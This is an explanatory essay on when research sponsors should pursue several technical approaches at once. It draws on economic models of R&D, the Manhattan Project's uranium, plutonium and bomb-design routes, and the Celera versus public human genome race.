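The rest of the difference comes from how much each attempt costs relative to what it can gain. In Scherer's example, a success is worth about $296,000 at the start, so the first experiment, with a 1% chance of success, is worth $2,960 and costs $1,000. The 108th is worth about $1,010, and the 109th is worth slightly less than it costs. If each experiment had a 20% chance, the same rule would stop at 19, still many more than RAND's three or four. A fighter prototype, by contrast, costs $10 million and can save at most $50 million and 30 months.

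RAND's number is therefore reasonable for large weapons, where each attempt is expensive and has a fair chance of success, but it is a poor guide when trials are cheap and unlikely to succeed. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and the designer of a drug to stop the body rejecting transplanted organs tried 367 molecules before finding a promising one. But a low chance of success justifies many trials only when success is worth enough to pay for them. Scherer found no schedule worth starting when the chance of success was 1% and the benefits were $7,500 a year or less.

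More than one success may also be worth having. Two drugs for the same disease may suit different patients, and a product that works may still sell badly. In samples of innovations, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of all the profits. Scherer simulated this pattern with throws at a dartboard that had 100 possible payoffs, averaging about $7,000. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, net payoffs were still rising at 100 throws, the most he tried. When each throw cost $8,000, the average net payoff was about $81,000 for 20 throws and $63,000 for 40. These totals depend heavily on whether a few throws hit the largest payoffs, so they are only a rough guide to how many approaches to run.

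### When nobody can list what might go wrong

Nelson and Scherer assumed that sponsors have a list of approaches with known costs and odds. Real projects often face unforeseeable uncertainty, the chance of events that planners could not have listed in advance.

De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, give the example of Circored, a plant for turning iron ore into briquettes by a new process. Its builders had a detailed list of risks, with a response to each. When they started the plant in 1999, hardly any of the listed problems occurred, but many others did, one after another. For each repair they had to cool the plant over several days, remove the explosive hydrogen and reheat the plant. It reached full operation in March 2001, by which time the project had new leaders.

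The Circored team ended up doing what management researchers call trial-and-error learning, in which a team keeps to one project but changes its plan, and sometimes its goal, as it learns more. In Scherer's series strategy, by contrast, the sponsor takes the next approach from a list it already has. The same researchers use "selectionism" to mean running several approaches independently and choosing the best one afterwards.

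*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares learning and selectionism in a computer simulation. It models problem solving as a search across a rugged landscape, where each point is one complete version of the project and its height is that version's payoff.

The subject terms for Sommer and Loch's paper include the NK model, a common method for generating such landscapes. In its standard form, a project consists of N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision's contribution to the payoff depends on that decision and K others, and a computer draws a random contribution for each combination of those choices. The height of the landscape is the payoff, which is the average of the N contributions. When K is zero, a team can improve each decision separately and will always reach the single highest peak. As K rises, the decisions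 interact more and the landscape has more peaks. In a local search, a team changes one decision at a time and keeps the change only if the payoff rises, so it can get stuck on a low peak.

For example, suppose an aircraft with a light engine and a small wing scores 6, and one with a heavy engine and a large wing scores 9. The mismatched versions score 3 (light engine, large wing) and 2 (heavy engine, small wing). A team that starts with the light engine and small wing will keep that design, because changing either part alone makes the aircraft worse. A team that starts with the heavy engine and small wing can reach 9 by changing the wing. Starting several teams in different places therefore raises the chance that one of them finds the best version. More teams are worth having when there are more peaks, meaning designs that no single change can improve.

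Unforeseeable uncertainty can undo this result. Suppose the aircraft will have to use rough runways, and nobody has foreseen this. If rough runways take two points off every version, the version that won in testing is still the best. But if they take five points off the heavy aircraft and none off the light one, the sponsor will choose the heavy aircraft, which is worth 4, over the light one, which is worth 6. The more the decisions interact, the more likely a missing factor is to change the ranking.

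Sommer and Loch varied whether there was unforeseeable uncertainty, how complex the project was, and how much learning and parallel trials cost. The best number of parallel trials rose with complexity when there was no unforeseeable uncertainty, but could fall when there was, because the trials became less informative as complexity grew. Trial-and-error learning then did better than selectionism, unless the team could run its trials in realistic conditions that would show their true performance. For example, a company that can put several products on sale and see which one customers buy can pick the best without knowing why it won.

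A simulation like this can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it occurs in real projects. Arend, in *Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights*, complains that enthusiasts have made NK modelling look better than it is and that even good journals have published misapplications of it. Even without the simulation, it seems safe enough to say that a test is a poor guide when it leaves out something that interacts with the design.

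De Meyer and colleagues used the comparison to recommend selectionism when parallel trials are cheap and learning is expensive, and learning in the opposite case. A team that can afford both can run many small experiments and revise them as it goes. When both are expensive, as with a new airliner, the team has to plan thoroughly and leave room in the design for changes. For complex projects in which nobody knows all the important factors, they suggest learning first and starting parallel trials once the team understands the project better. Circored fits this advice fairly well, since its team succeeded by persisting with one plant while companies with competing technologies failed. But it is one case, and the researchers chose it after the result was known.

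### Choosing between parallel and series work

A deadline is the most obvious reason to run approaches in parallel. Nelson thought the strategy most suitable when nobody knew enough to choose an approach with confidence and there was too little time to try them in turn. His favourite example was the wartime atomic bomb project. When time mattered less, he preferred more background research before anyone began development. High stakes also favour parallel work, because each month of delay matters more.

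Parallel work also needs early stages that are cheap compared with the whole. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered the case for it clearest when a prototype cost little beside the complete system, the technical advance was large, and it was quite uncertain which alternative was best. In the fighter example, if each prototype cost $15 million instead of $10 million, pursuing two at once would cost $98 million, against $95 million for one, but would still be about seven months quicker.

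Running approaches one after another is better when each attempt teaches a lot about the next, and when few people can do the work. In a comment printed with Klein's 1962 paper, Scherer argued that it was often better to put most of the best engineers on one approach than to spread them over several. Nelson's calculations leave this out, since they give the second prototype the same 40% chance as the first. The gain from running both is smaller if the second team is weaker or takes good people from the first. Scherer had also seen whole projects run late because managers had too many alternatives to evaluate and fell far behind.

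The two economists disagreed about how uncertain development was. Scherer guessed that less than 30% of the delays and cost changes in the programmes he had studied came from technical difficulties that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. He attributed the rest to causes such as optimistic sales pitches, shortages of money and changes of mind. If he was right, better planning would remove much of the need for parallel approaches. Klein replied that he wanted much more evidence, and that problems that seem obvious afterwards may not have been obvious to the people making the decision.

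Their disagreement about early tests matters more for down-selection, which saves money only if sponsors can find out early which approaches are good. Klein had some evidence that they can. In eight missile programmes, the errors in predicted completion dates fell fairly steadily as work went on, although in one the predictions at first got worse. He also thought it was usually clear whether a jet engine would be good once developers had spent a third to a half of the money on it.

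Scherer answered that early tests show whether a design is feasible and how well it performs, but reliability, running costs and military usefulness usually stay uncertain until late. A sponsor that drops designs early will therefore choose by performance, and may discard a slower aircraft that would have been far more reliable. Klein's findings give this some support. In ten of the dozen airborne radar programmes he examined, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

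In the fighter example, the advantage of building prototypes in parallel depends on how accurate the tests are. Nelson assumed that a prototype always reveals whether its design is good. If the test is instead right three times in four, for good and poor designs alike, an air force with two prototypes completes a good design 52% of the time, compared with 64% if the test were perfect. The average cost rises from $88 million to $94 million and the average time from 50.8 months to 54.4. Two prototypes are still quicker than one, but they cost $4 million more, and at $1 million a month the time saved is worth only $3.6 million, so the parallel strategy no longer has an advantage.

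A sponsor that distrusts its early tests can keep more than one approach going for longer. Nelson suggested in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that it might even be worth fully developing several systems and choosing between them once their performance and production costs were known. In his fighter example, completing two designs would cost $180 million, $90 million more than completing one. The extra spending could be worthwhile if the air force meant to buy thousands of aircraft, since a small difference in the cost or reliability of each would soon be worth more than $90 million across the fleet.

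## The Manhattan Project's routes to fissile material and to a bomb

Nelson's favourite example of parallel work is the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb project that the US Army took over in 1942. It needed kilograms of a fissile material, one that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further atoms. Scientists knew of two suitable materials, and both were scarce. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, and plutonium hardly existed.

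Nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes, forms of one element with different weights, so they behave alike in chemical reactions. Enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, therefore depends on a weight difference of about 1%.

### How each route worked

Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. At best, one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043, which takes natural uranium from 0.720% to 0.723% uranium-235. Reaching 90% would take at least 1,660 stages, and in December 1942 the project planned a plant with 4,600.

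Electromagnetic separation, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley, sends electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. One pass enriches uranium far more than one diffusion stage does, but each machine handles very little material.

A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather at the outer wall. Thermal diffusion uses heat instead. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, put liquid uranium hexafluoride between two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall and rises to the top.

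Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating isotopes. When uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium within days, and chemists can extract the plutonium because it is a different element. But nobody had yet built a working reactor, and the extraction process would have to be scaled up about a billionfold from the laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010).

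### Conant's argument against choosing

Early in 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that it should be possible to pick the best methods of making fissile material by the next summer (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). The contracts he listed were small, with $100,000 for work towards a centrifuge pilot plant and $50,000 for work towards one for diffusion. The government could afford to keep many methods going at that price, but full-scale plants would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

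In May, Bush's deputy on the project, the chemist James Conant, argued against dropping any of five methods. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, he wrote that all five looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could easily make one six months or a year slower than another. Discarding some at that stage might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Other accounts of that month list four methods: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and reactors. The fifth seems to have been a second kind of reactor, which used heavy water.

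Conant's argument was mainly about time, since he thought several methods would probably work in the end. Suppose each method is equally likely to finish at any point in a 12-month period, independently of the others. On average, a planner who backs one method will have a result six months into the period, compared with four months for two methods and two months for five. Backing five instead of one therefore saves four months, which matters a lot if, as Conant feared, a three-month delay could be fatal.

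According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant feared this because he reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, the Germans would probably succeed with one too, and they might be a year ahead. He also admitted a less noble motive, which was that if he approved only some physicists' work, the others might complain publicly. But he saw much less need to hurry or bet heavily if military leaders thought atomic bombs would only supplement other weapons.

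On 23 May, the scientists in charge of the methods met and recommended taking all of them forward. Conant later played down his own part, telling Groueff in *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965) that the recommendation came from the group and applied only if the urgency justified an all-out effort. He thought only the president knew enough about the rest of the war to judge that, and he did not know whether Roosevelt had considered it. Roosevelt approved the plan in June, after asking Bush whether he had the money.

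### The first cuts

General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. In October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb, and they answered that they could do so to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. When he had to choose between a good method and a promising one, his rule was to build both, because time mattered more than money.

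Even so, the project dropped the centrifuge in November. Parts of the trial machine kept failing because of severe vibrations, and Atomic Archive notes that a pilot plant looked impractical in the near future. The decision was reasonable on that evidence and saved the cost of a plant, but it was not a good guide to the method's eventual worth, since centrifuges later replaced gaseous diffusion as the more efficient way to enrich uranium.

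Groves then asked a committee of engineers under Warren Lewis of MIT to review the remaining routes. The project's governing committee, chaired by Bush, reported their conclusions that December in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), from the National Security Archive. The engineers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance of success and thought reactors might produce results soonest. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical because making a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 machines. They wanted only a small electromagnetic plant, to make samples for physicists to measure.

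Conant disagreed about the electromagnetic method. He thought it might make enough uranium for a bomb in 1944, and the leaders compromised on the size of the plant. Bush's committee had hoped in June to narrow four methods to one or two within six months, but it had narrowed them only to three and thought it unsafe to drop another.

To save time, Groves also skipped pilot plants and went straight from laboratory research to full-scale construction. The project therefore never had the cheap intermediate tests that usually make parallel approaches affordable. The December report estimated the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million but said that nobody could estimate it closely. The Department of Energy puts the final cost at about $2.2 billion.

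### The crisis of 1944 and the chain of plants

The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, was the first uranium plant to run at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its first set of machines leaked, shook out of alignment and short-circuited, and Groves shut that set down in December 1943. By the end of February 1944, the second set had made only about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12% uranium-235. The first four sets began running together in April, four months late.

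Gaseous diffusion was in worse trouble, because nobody could make a good enough barrier for its plant, K-25, which was already well under construction. By this time even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it. Physicists had also warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as they had previously thought.

Groves had already begun to give up the idea of choosing a single enrichment method. In March 1943 he had approved a second stage at Y-12 to enrich the output of the first. Late that summer the project cut K-25's target from full enrichment to about 50%, removing the most troublesome part of the plant, and planned to send its product to Y-12 for further enrichment.

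In the spring of 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, suggested adding thermal diffusion. Abelson had continued to develop the process for the Navy after the bomb project passed it over. It could not economically make bomb material, but Oppenheimer saw that its slightly enriched product could feed the other plants. An electromagnetic machine can process only so much uranium a day, so it collects more uranium-235 when the feed is richer. If the feed improved from 0.72% to 0.9% uranium-235, for example, the machine would collect about a quarter more.

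Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant. S-50 used steam from the power station built for K-25 and began production in early 1945. At first, both S-50 and K-25 fed Y-12 directly. In February, the managers concluded that the best sequence was S-50 to K-25 to Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this.

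| Route | Estimated cost in December 1942 | Enrichment | Part in the 1945 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | Not in the plan | Slight | First step for uranium |
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | About 50% in the 1943 plan, less in practice | Middle step for uranium |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | $10 million for a small plant, which later grew greatly | 80–89% by spring 1945 | Final step for uranium |
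| Centrifuge | Research only | No production | None |
| Reactors (Hanford, Washington) | $100 million | None needed | Plutonium |

The final enrichment figure comes from *The atomic bomb* (2026), which also puts the total uranium available for the bomb at about 64 kg. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, produced about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month from January to June 1945, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*. The electromagnetic method mattered most for meeting the deadline, but the government began to shut the plant down soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was cheaper.

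### Gun and implosion

Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs in parallel. The simplest was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another, so that together they were large enough to explode. Implosion used ordinary explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The gun design drew on long experience with artillery and had first priority for both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on implosion as a backup, and a smaller group worked on a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

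Most of the early work went into a 17-foot plutonium gun called Thin Man, because a working plutonium gun could have been adapted for uranium with few changes. Some atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. If this happens often enough, the chain reaction starts before the gun has brought the two pieces of fissile material fully together, and the bomb fizzles. Plutonium was known to have this problem, but the only samples had come from a particle accelerator.

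In April 1944, Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium. Its rate of spontaneous fission was five times higher than the earlier sample's. A veteran of the project recalls in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009) that the cause was a trace of a heavier isotope, plutonium-240. The earlier measurements were a poor guide because they used plutonium made in a different way from the plutonium that would go into the bomb.

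By July the result was beyond reasonable doubt, and it ruled out the plutonium gun. The project could make plutonium but had no bomb that could use it, and it did not have enough uranium for a uranium gun. Within two weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He told Groves that for a month the laboratory would wind down the related plutonium work in a way that let it resume with no more than a month's loss, in case the physicists had misread the measurements.

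Implosion was far from ready. The explosives had to crush the plutonium with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had done before. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the experimenters lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an established organisation. The laboratory worked on each part of the problem in several ways at once and probably settled the design at the end of February 1945.

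Groves reluctantly agreed to test the plutonium bomb. Plutonium was so scarce that one team designed a steel vessel to contain the blast of the ordinary explosives and save the plutonium if the bomb fizzled (*The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, 2021). On 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, the bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which left no doubt that it worked. Few technical programmes have such a clear test, and most of the project's earlier decisions also rested on measurable quantities, such as grams of uranium and rates of fission.

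The uranium gun bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August without a prior nuclear test, because physicists were confident in its simpler design and there was not enough uranium to spare. The implosion bomb was dropped on Nagasaki three days later.

### Combining the approaches

Lenfle argues that Nelson and later economists left out much of what happened when they used the project as an example of choosing among rival approaches once their prospects became clearer. The project's leaders did drop some approaches, but they also combined methods that had begun as competitors, added one they had earlier rejected, and moved most of a laboratory from its first choice to its backup. A sponsor that thinks only about picking a winner may overlook these other options.

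Lenfle describes the project as a pure contest between methods until the crisis of summer 1944, when he says it began to combine them. The Department of Energy's history shows a more gradual change, since the decision to use K-25 as a feeder for Y-12 came almost a year earlier. This supports his main point but makes the crisis a less complete explanation. The sponsor could also have begun combining methods without a crisis.

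Groves could not explain why it took so long to see a use for thermal diffusion. In a passage from his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column*, he guessed that when his staff first studied the process, they were looking for a single method that would make the final product, which thermal diffusion could not do.

Secrecy probably made this worse. Conant recalled that only he and one other scientific adviser could visit every site. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research. In his account at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Abelson said he was told to take a one-page summary of his results to the balcony of a Washington theatre at eight o'clock, for a man who would identify himself. This was how the results reached Los Alamos. A sponsor of parallel approaches can share results between teams, but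 this one often chose not to, and nearly missed a useful combination as a result.

The uranium plants were also unusually easy to combine. Each took in uranium and produced uranium with a higher share of the lighter isotope, so one plant's product could feed the next. The gun and implosion designs had no such common product. The laboratory could move people and knowledge from one to the other, but it could not use a partly finished gun in an implosion bomb. Whether a funder can combine approaches depends on the approaches themselves, and Lenfle leaves the exact conditions for further research.

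### Which routes were necessary

Two routes produced a bomb by August 1945. The uranium plants supplied material for the gun-type bomb, and the reactors supplied plutonium for the implosion bomb. The table gives a rough judgement of what would have happened if the project had kept only one source of material and one design, and nothing else had changed.

| Source and design | Weapon by August 1945? |
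|---|---|
| Reactors and implosion | Yes, as Trinity showed |
| Reactors and gun | No, because the bomb would have fizzled |
| Electromagnetic separation and gun | Possibly, but probably somewhat later |
| Gaseous diffusion and gun | Unlikely, because the barrier came too late for full enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion and gun | No, because the enrichment was too slight |
| Centrifuge and gun | Very unlikely, given the state of the machines |

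The electromagnetic row is the hardest to judge. Lenfle thinks that combining the plants very probably saved the uranium route. It certainly raised output, but Y-12 could already produce highly enriched uranium by itself, so combining them may only have saved time. Nobody has established how much of the 36 kg that Y-12 made in the first half of 1945 was due to the enriched feed from the other plants. If it was a quarter, Y-12 would have been 9 kg short without that feed and needed two more months.

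If the electromagnetic route would have been enough, then two of the four routes under discussion in May 1942 would have worked with the right bomb design. A planner who picked one route at random would then have had a 50% chance of success. Picking two would have raised the chance to 83%, and any three would have included at least one that worked. In hindsight, the project did not need to pay for all four, but cutting to one would have been very risky.

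Expert advice did not remove this risk. In a 1941 review, now in the National Security Archive, scientists judged the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion to be the separation methods closest to practical use. Of the six possible pairs of routes, that is the only one that would have failed. The Lewis committee did better by recommending reactors as well as gaseous diffusion, although its first choice alone would have missed the deadline. DuPont, which built the plutonium plants, had thought there was little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945, and Conant was also especially doubtful.

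All the routes depended on the material being able to explode. Physicists put the chance at 95% or better for uranium-235, so there was little risk that every route would fail for this reason. They were less sure of plutonium, which gave the project a reason to keep the uranium routes even if making plutonium in reactors turned out to be quicker.

### Did spreading the work cause delay?

Putting all the money and people into one route might have made it faster. The uranium plants ran short of equipment, and Y-12's magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. But the main methods had separate research centres, at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago, and separate industrial contractors, and moving chemists from the plutonium work to Y-12 would not have stopped its coils short-circuiting. Many of the worst delays came from building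 full-scale plants without pilot plants, which a project in the same hurry might well have done even with a single route.

Los Alamos is a better example of the drawback of spreading effort, because the gun and implosion programs drew on the same staff. For more than a year, the laboratory put most of its effort into a plutonium gun that, in hindsight, could not work. Moving to implosion earlier would probably have produced a finished design sooner, but the bomb would have been ready sooner only if there had been enough plutonium for it. The small backup group was valuable because without it, the laboratory would have had to start on implosion from almost nothing in July 1944, a year before Trinity.

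The larger burden probably fell on the rest of the war effort. Conant remembered a tremendous struggle over the top-priority rating that let Groves take workers and materials from other war production. Some officials thought the project was wasting resources that the armed forces needed. Whether the months gained justified this burden depended on the German threat, and Bush's committee called its comparisons with enemy progress "nearly pure speculation". The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, without having come close to building one.

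### One success with an almost unlimited budget

The Manhattan Project's success is, on its own, weak evidence that parallel approaches work. Suppose two theories seem equally likely, one that programmes using parallel approaches succeed 75% of the time and the other that they succeed 50% of the time. A single success raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to only 60%. Even that is too high if people study the project because it succeeded, since a failed programme would not have become the standard example.

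Lenfle argues that wartime conditions do not limit his findings, because the budget let managers try a wide range of strategies. This is fair as a claim about what a sponsor can do with parallel approaches, since one case is enough to show that rival approaches can become successive steps in a process. But we cannot learn from one case how often this happens, or whether a funder with a tenth of the money should start as many approaches. Groves could correct a mistake by building another plant, whereas most funders would have to take the money from another approach.

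Evidence from other projects is mixed. Lenfle and a co-author, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), found that the first American ballistic missile projects also combined parallel trials with trial and error. But *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. Both projects are famous successes, so a funder cannot tell from that which strategy to copy.

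The project's own records are better evidence, because its advisers wrote down their rankings before they knew the results. Those rankings changed within a year or so, and the routes that produced the bombs included one that the engineers had called impractical and one that its own builder had thought unlikely to be ready. A funder can conclude that confident early choices were dangerous on this problem. Finding out how dangerous they usually are would require collecting the early rankings of many ambitious projects, including the ones that failed.

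## Races between rivals and the sequencing of the human genome

Thermal diffusion was available to the Manhattan Project in 1944 because the Navy had kept paying for it after the bomb project passed it over. This is the best argument for independent rivals as well as, or instead of, one sponsor with several teams. When several backers decide separately, one of them may continue work on a method that a single sponsor would have mistakenly dropped.

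Rivals may also work faster because they are afraid of losing. But a race may attract more entrants than the result justifies, and rivals have reasons to hide their findings from one another and may cut corners to finish first.

### How many teams enter

Suppose the first team to solve a problem collects $10 million, whether from a patent, a market or a prize. Each team spends $0.5 million for an independent 10% chance of solving it, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. With n teams in the race, each can expect, in millions of dollars,

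10 × (1 − 0.9^n) / n

A team with no rivals can expect $1 million, twice the $500,000 it spends, so others have a reason to enter. With 16 teams, each can expect about $509,000, which still covers its spending. A seventeenth team would lower that to about $490,000, so it stays out.

If the result is worth V to society, the nth team adds V × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1), and another team is worth having as long as this is more than $0.5 million.

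| Value of the result to society | Best number of teams | Net benefit with the best number | Net benefit with 16 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 7 | $1.7m | $0.1m |
| $25m | 16 | $12.4m | $12.4m |
| $50m | 22 | $34.1m | $32.7m |

In the top row, the nine extra teams raise the chance of success from 52% to 81%, but their cost uses up nearly all the benefit. In the bottom row, the race draws six teams too few, but the loss is small compared with what society still gains.

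A race can draw too many teams even when the winner of the race does not collect the result's full value to society. If the result in the example were worth $15 million to society, the best number of teams would be 11, but 16 would still enter. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, found that competing firms may overinvest in this situation, even when research also becomes more expensive as they do more of it. He also considered a case in which firms can make different discoveries. Together they may then produce more knowledge than is worth paying for, even though each firm does less research than would be best for society.

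The calculation leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner. It also assumes that the teams' chances are independent, which overstates the value of a race if rivals choose methods that are too alike, as Dasgupta and Maskin argued. The race to sequence the human genome bears on both points, because the two sides used different methods and one changed its timetable when the other appeared.

### Two ways to sequence a genome

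A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which scientists write as a sequence of four chemical letters. *The Human Genome Consortium paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that the human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, 25 times as many as any genome sequenced before it. Machines could read only short pieces of a chromosome, so software then joined the pieces whose ends overlapped. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares the task to a jigsaw puzzle. The human genome is especially difficult to assemble because it is full of repeated passages, so a piece may seem to fit in many places.

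The US government began the Human Genome Project, a public programme, in 1990, and five other countries joined. The project dealt with repeats by mapping the genome before sequencing it. As *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes, its scientists broke the genome into fragments of about 150,000 letters and copied each one in bacteria. They worked out where the fragments belonged and then sequenced them one by one. Because the software assembled pieces from only one fragment at a time, it could not wrongly join them to a repeat on another chromosome. The method was slow and laborious. The project had a budget of $3 billion and was expected to take 15 years.

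The alternative, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, did without the map. Scientists broke up the entire genome at random, read millions of pieces and assembled them by computer. They read both ends of longer fragments, so they knew roughly how far apart the two reads should be. This helped the software assemble the sequence across repeated stretches of DNA.

Reading pieces of a genome at random leaves some of it unread. If the pieces cover the genome c times over on average, the chance that they miss any given letter is about e^(−c). Celera, the company that used this method on the human genome, read 27 million pieces, enough to cover it 5.11 times. In the idealised calculation, this misses 0.6% of the letters, or about 17 million, scattered over some 160,000 gaps. The method therefore depended heavily on pairs of pieces that spanned the gaps and linked the sequence on either side.

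### The challenge of 1998

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that Celera would sequence the human genome in three years, four years ahead of the public project, and build a commercial database. The heads of the largest public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to post new sequence online within 24 hours. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, two of them, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in St Louis, had already followed a similar policy when sequencing the genome of a roundworm. Celera's plan broke with the agreement by releasing data every three months. Venter told his critics that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

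The budgets of Celera and the public project don't give a fair comparison of their methods. Celera's is usually estimated at about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's $3 billion, but the $3 billion also paid for maps, better sequencing technology and the genomes of smaller organisms. The US genome institute later estimated that the public draft alone had cost about $300 million worldwide. Celera could also download everything the public project posted, while the public scientists had to wait for whatever Celera chose to release.

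The public project asked for more money, moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and made a rough draft its first priority. The directors of its main centres debated the new plan for most of a day before agreeing to aim for coverage of the genome by spring 2000. This put heavy strain on the groups making the map, who had not expected to finish it so soon. But the project had already tested the method it was speeding up. In the mid-1990s, the American programme had paid for pilot projects that were to sequence about 3% of the genome before it brought in more laboratories.

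By May 2000 the public project had 85% of the genome in draft. Strivens (2000), in *Life Will Never Be the Same*, reported from that month's genome meeting that scientists were still debating whether the shotgun method could work on a genome as large as the human one. On 26 June, President Clinton stood between Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, and announced that both teams had a draft. The tie was negotiated, since neither side had published anything yet.

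Celera and the public project published their papers in the same week of February 2001, and the public draft covered 94% of the genome. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project kept filling gaps and correcting errors until it announced in April 2003 that it had finished. Even this version lacked the most repetitive regions, which scientists could not yet read. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled them in. Eugene Myers, who had led the work on Celera's assembly software, was a co-author of that paper.

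### How independent was Celera's sequence?

Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, recalled waiting almost three years to see whether Celera could sequence the genome faster, more cheaply and more completely than the public project. Celera's paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, did not settle the matter, because both of its assemblies combine the company's data with the public project's. Celera's scientists had cut the public sequence into pieces of 550 letters, enough to cover the regions it came from 2.9 times over, and entered these into the computer with their own data.

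The public project's leaders objected. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002) concluded that Celera's paper was not a meaningful test of the shotgun method, because Celera had cut up sequence that the public project had already assembled, in a way that made it easy to reassemble. Random pieces that cover a region 2.9 times would miss about 5% of it. Celera's pieces were cut at regular intervals so that each overlapped the next, which left no gaps and let a computer easily put them back in order.

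Myers and his colleagues replied in the same journal that cutting up the public data had removed the public project's view of how its sequence fitted together. They said the large-scale structure of their assembly came from Celera's own paired pieces.

The critics seem right that the paper could not show how well Celera would have done alone, because it included no assembly made only from the company's data. But Waterston and colleagues did not claim that the method could not work. In 2004 Celera's scientists published an assembly from the company's reads alone, and it agreed fairly well with the finished public sequence, although it handled duplicated regions badly. The shotgun method could therefore produce a useful draft of the human genome, but the evidence came three years after the papers that were supposed to decide the race.

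Celera used data that the public project had released openly, which made its work faster but less independent. A funder who counted two successes in 2001 would therefore have overestimated how much protection the second one gave. An error in the public data could have passed into Celera's sequence. If the public project had failed altogether, Celera would probably still have produced a sequence, but with more gaps than the one it published.

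### The cost of restricting access

From 2001 anyone could look at Celera's sequence, and academics could use it without charge for non-commercial research. Nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said they paid because they did not want to wait.

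The economist Heidi Williams used these restrictions to measure how a company's control over the use of a gene affects research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), she identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of all known human genes, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and each gene became free to use once it was resequenced.

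By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affected disease or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with. When Williams accounted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to 20–30%.

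She then made two comparisons that do not depend on the Celera genes being as promising as the rest. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that publications about them rose in the year after Celera lost control of them. Second, she compared the genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, two groups that had attracted similar interest beforehand. The later group soon had as many new papers each year as the earlier one, but scientists still knew less about what its genes did. Her results were consistent with each extra year of restrictions causing the permanent loss of one year's research.

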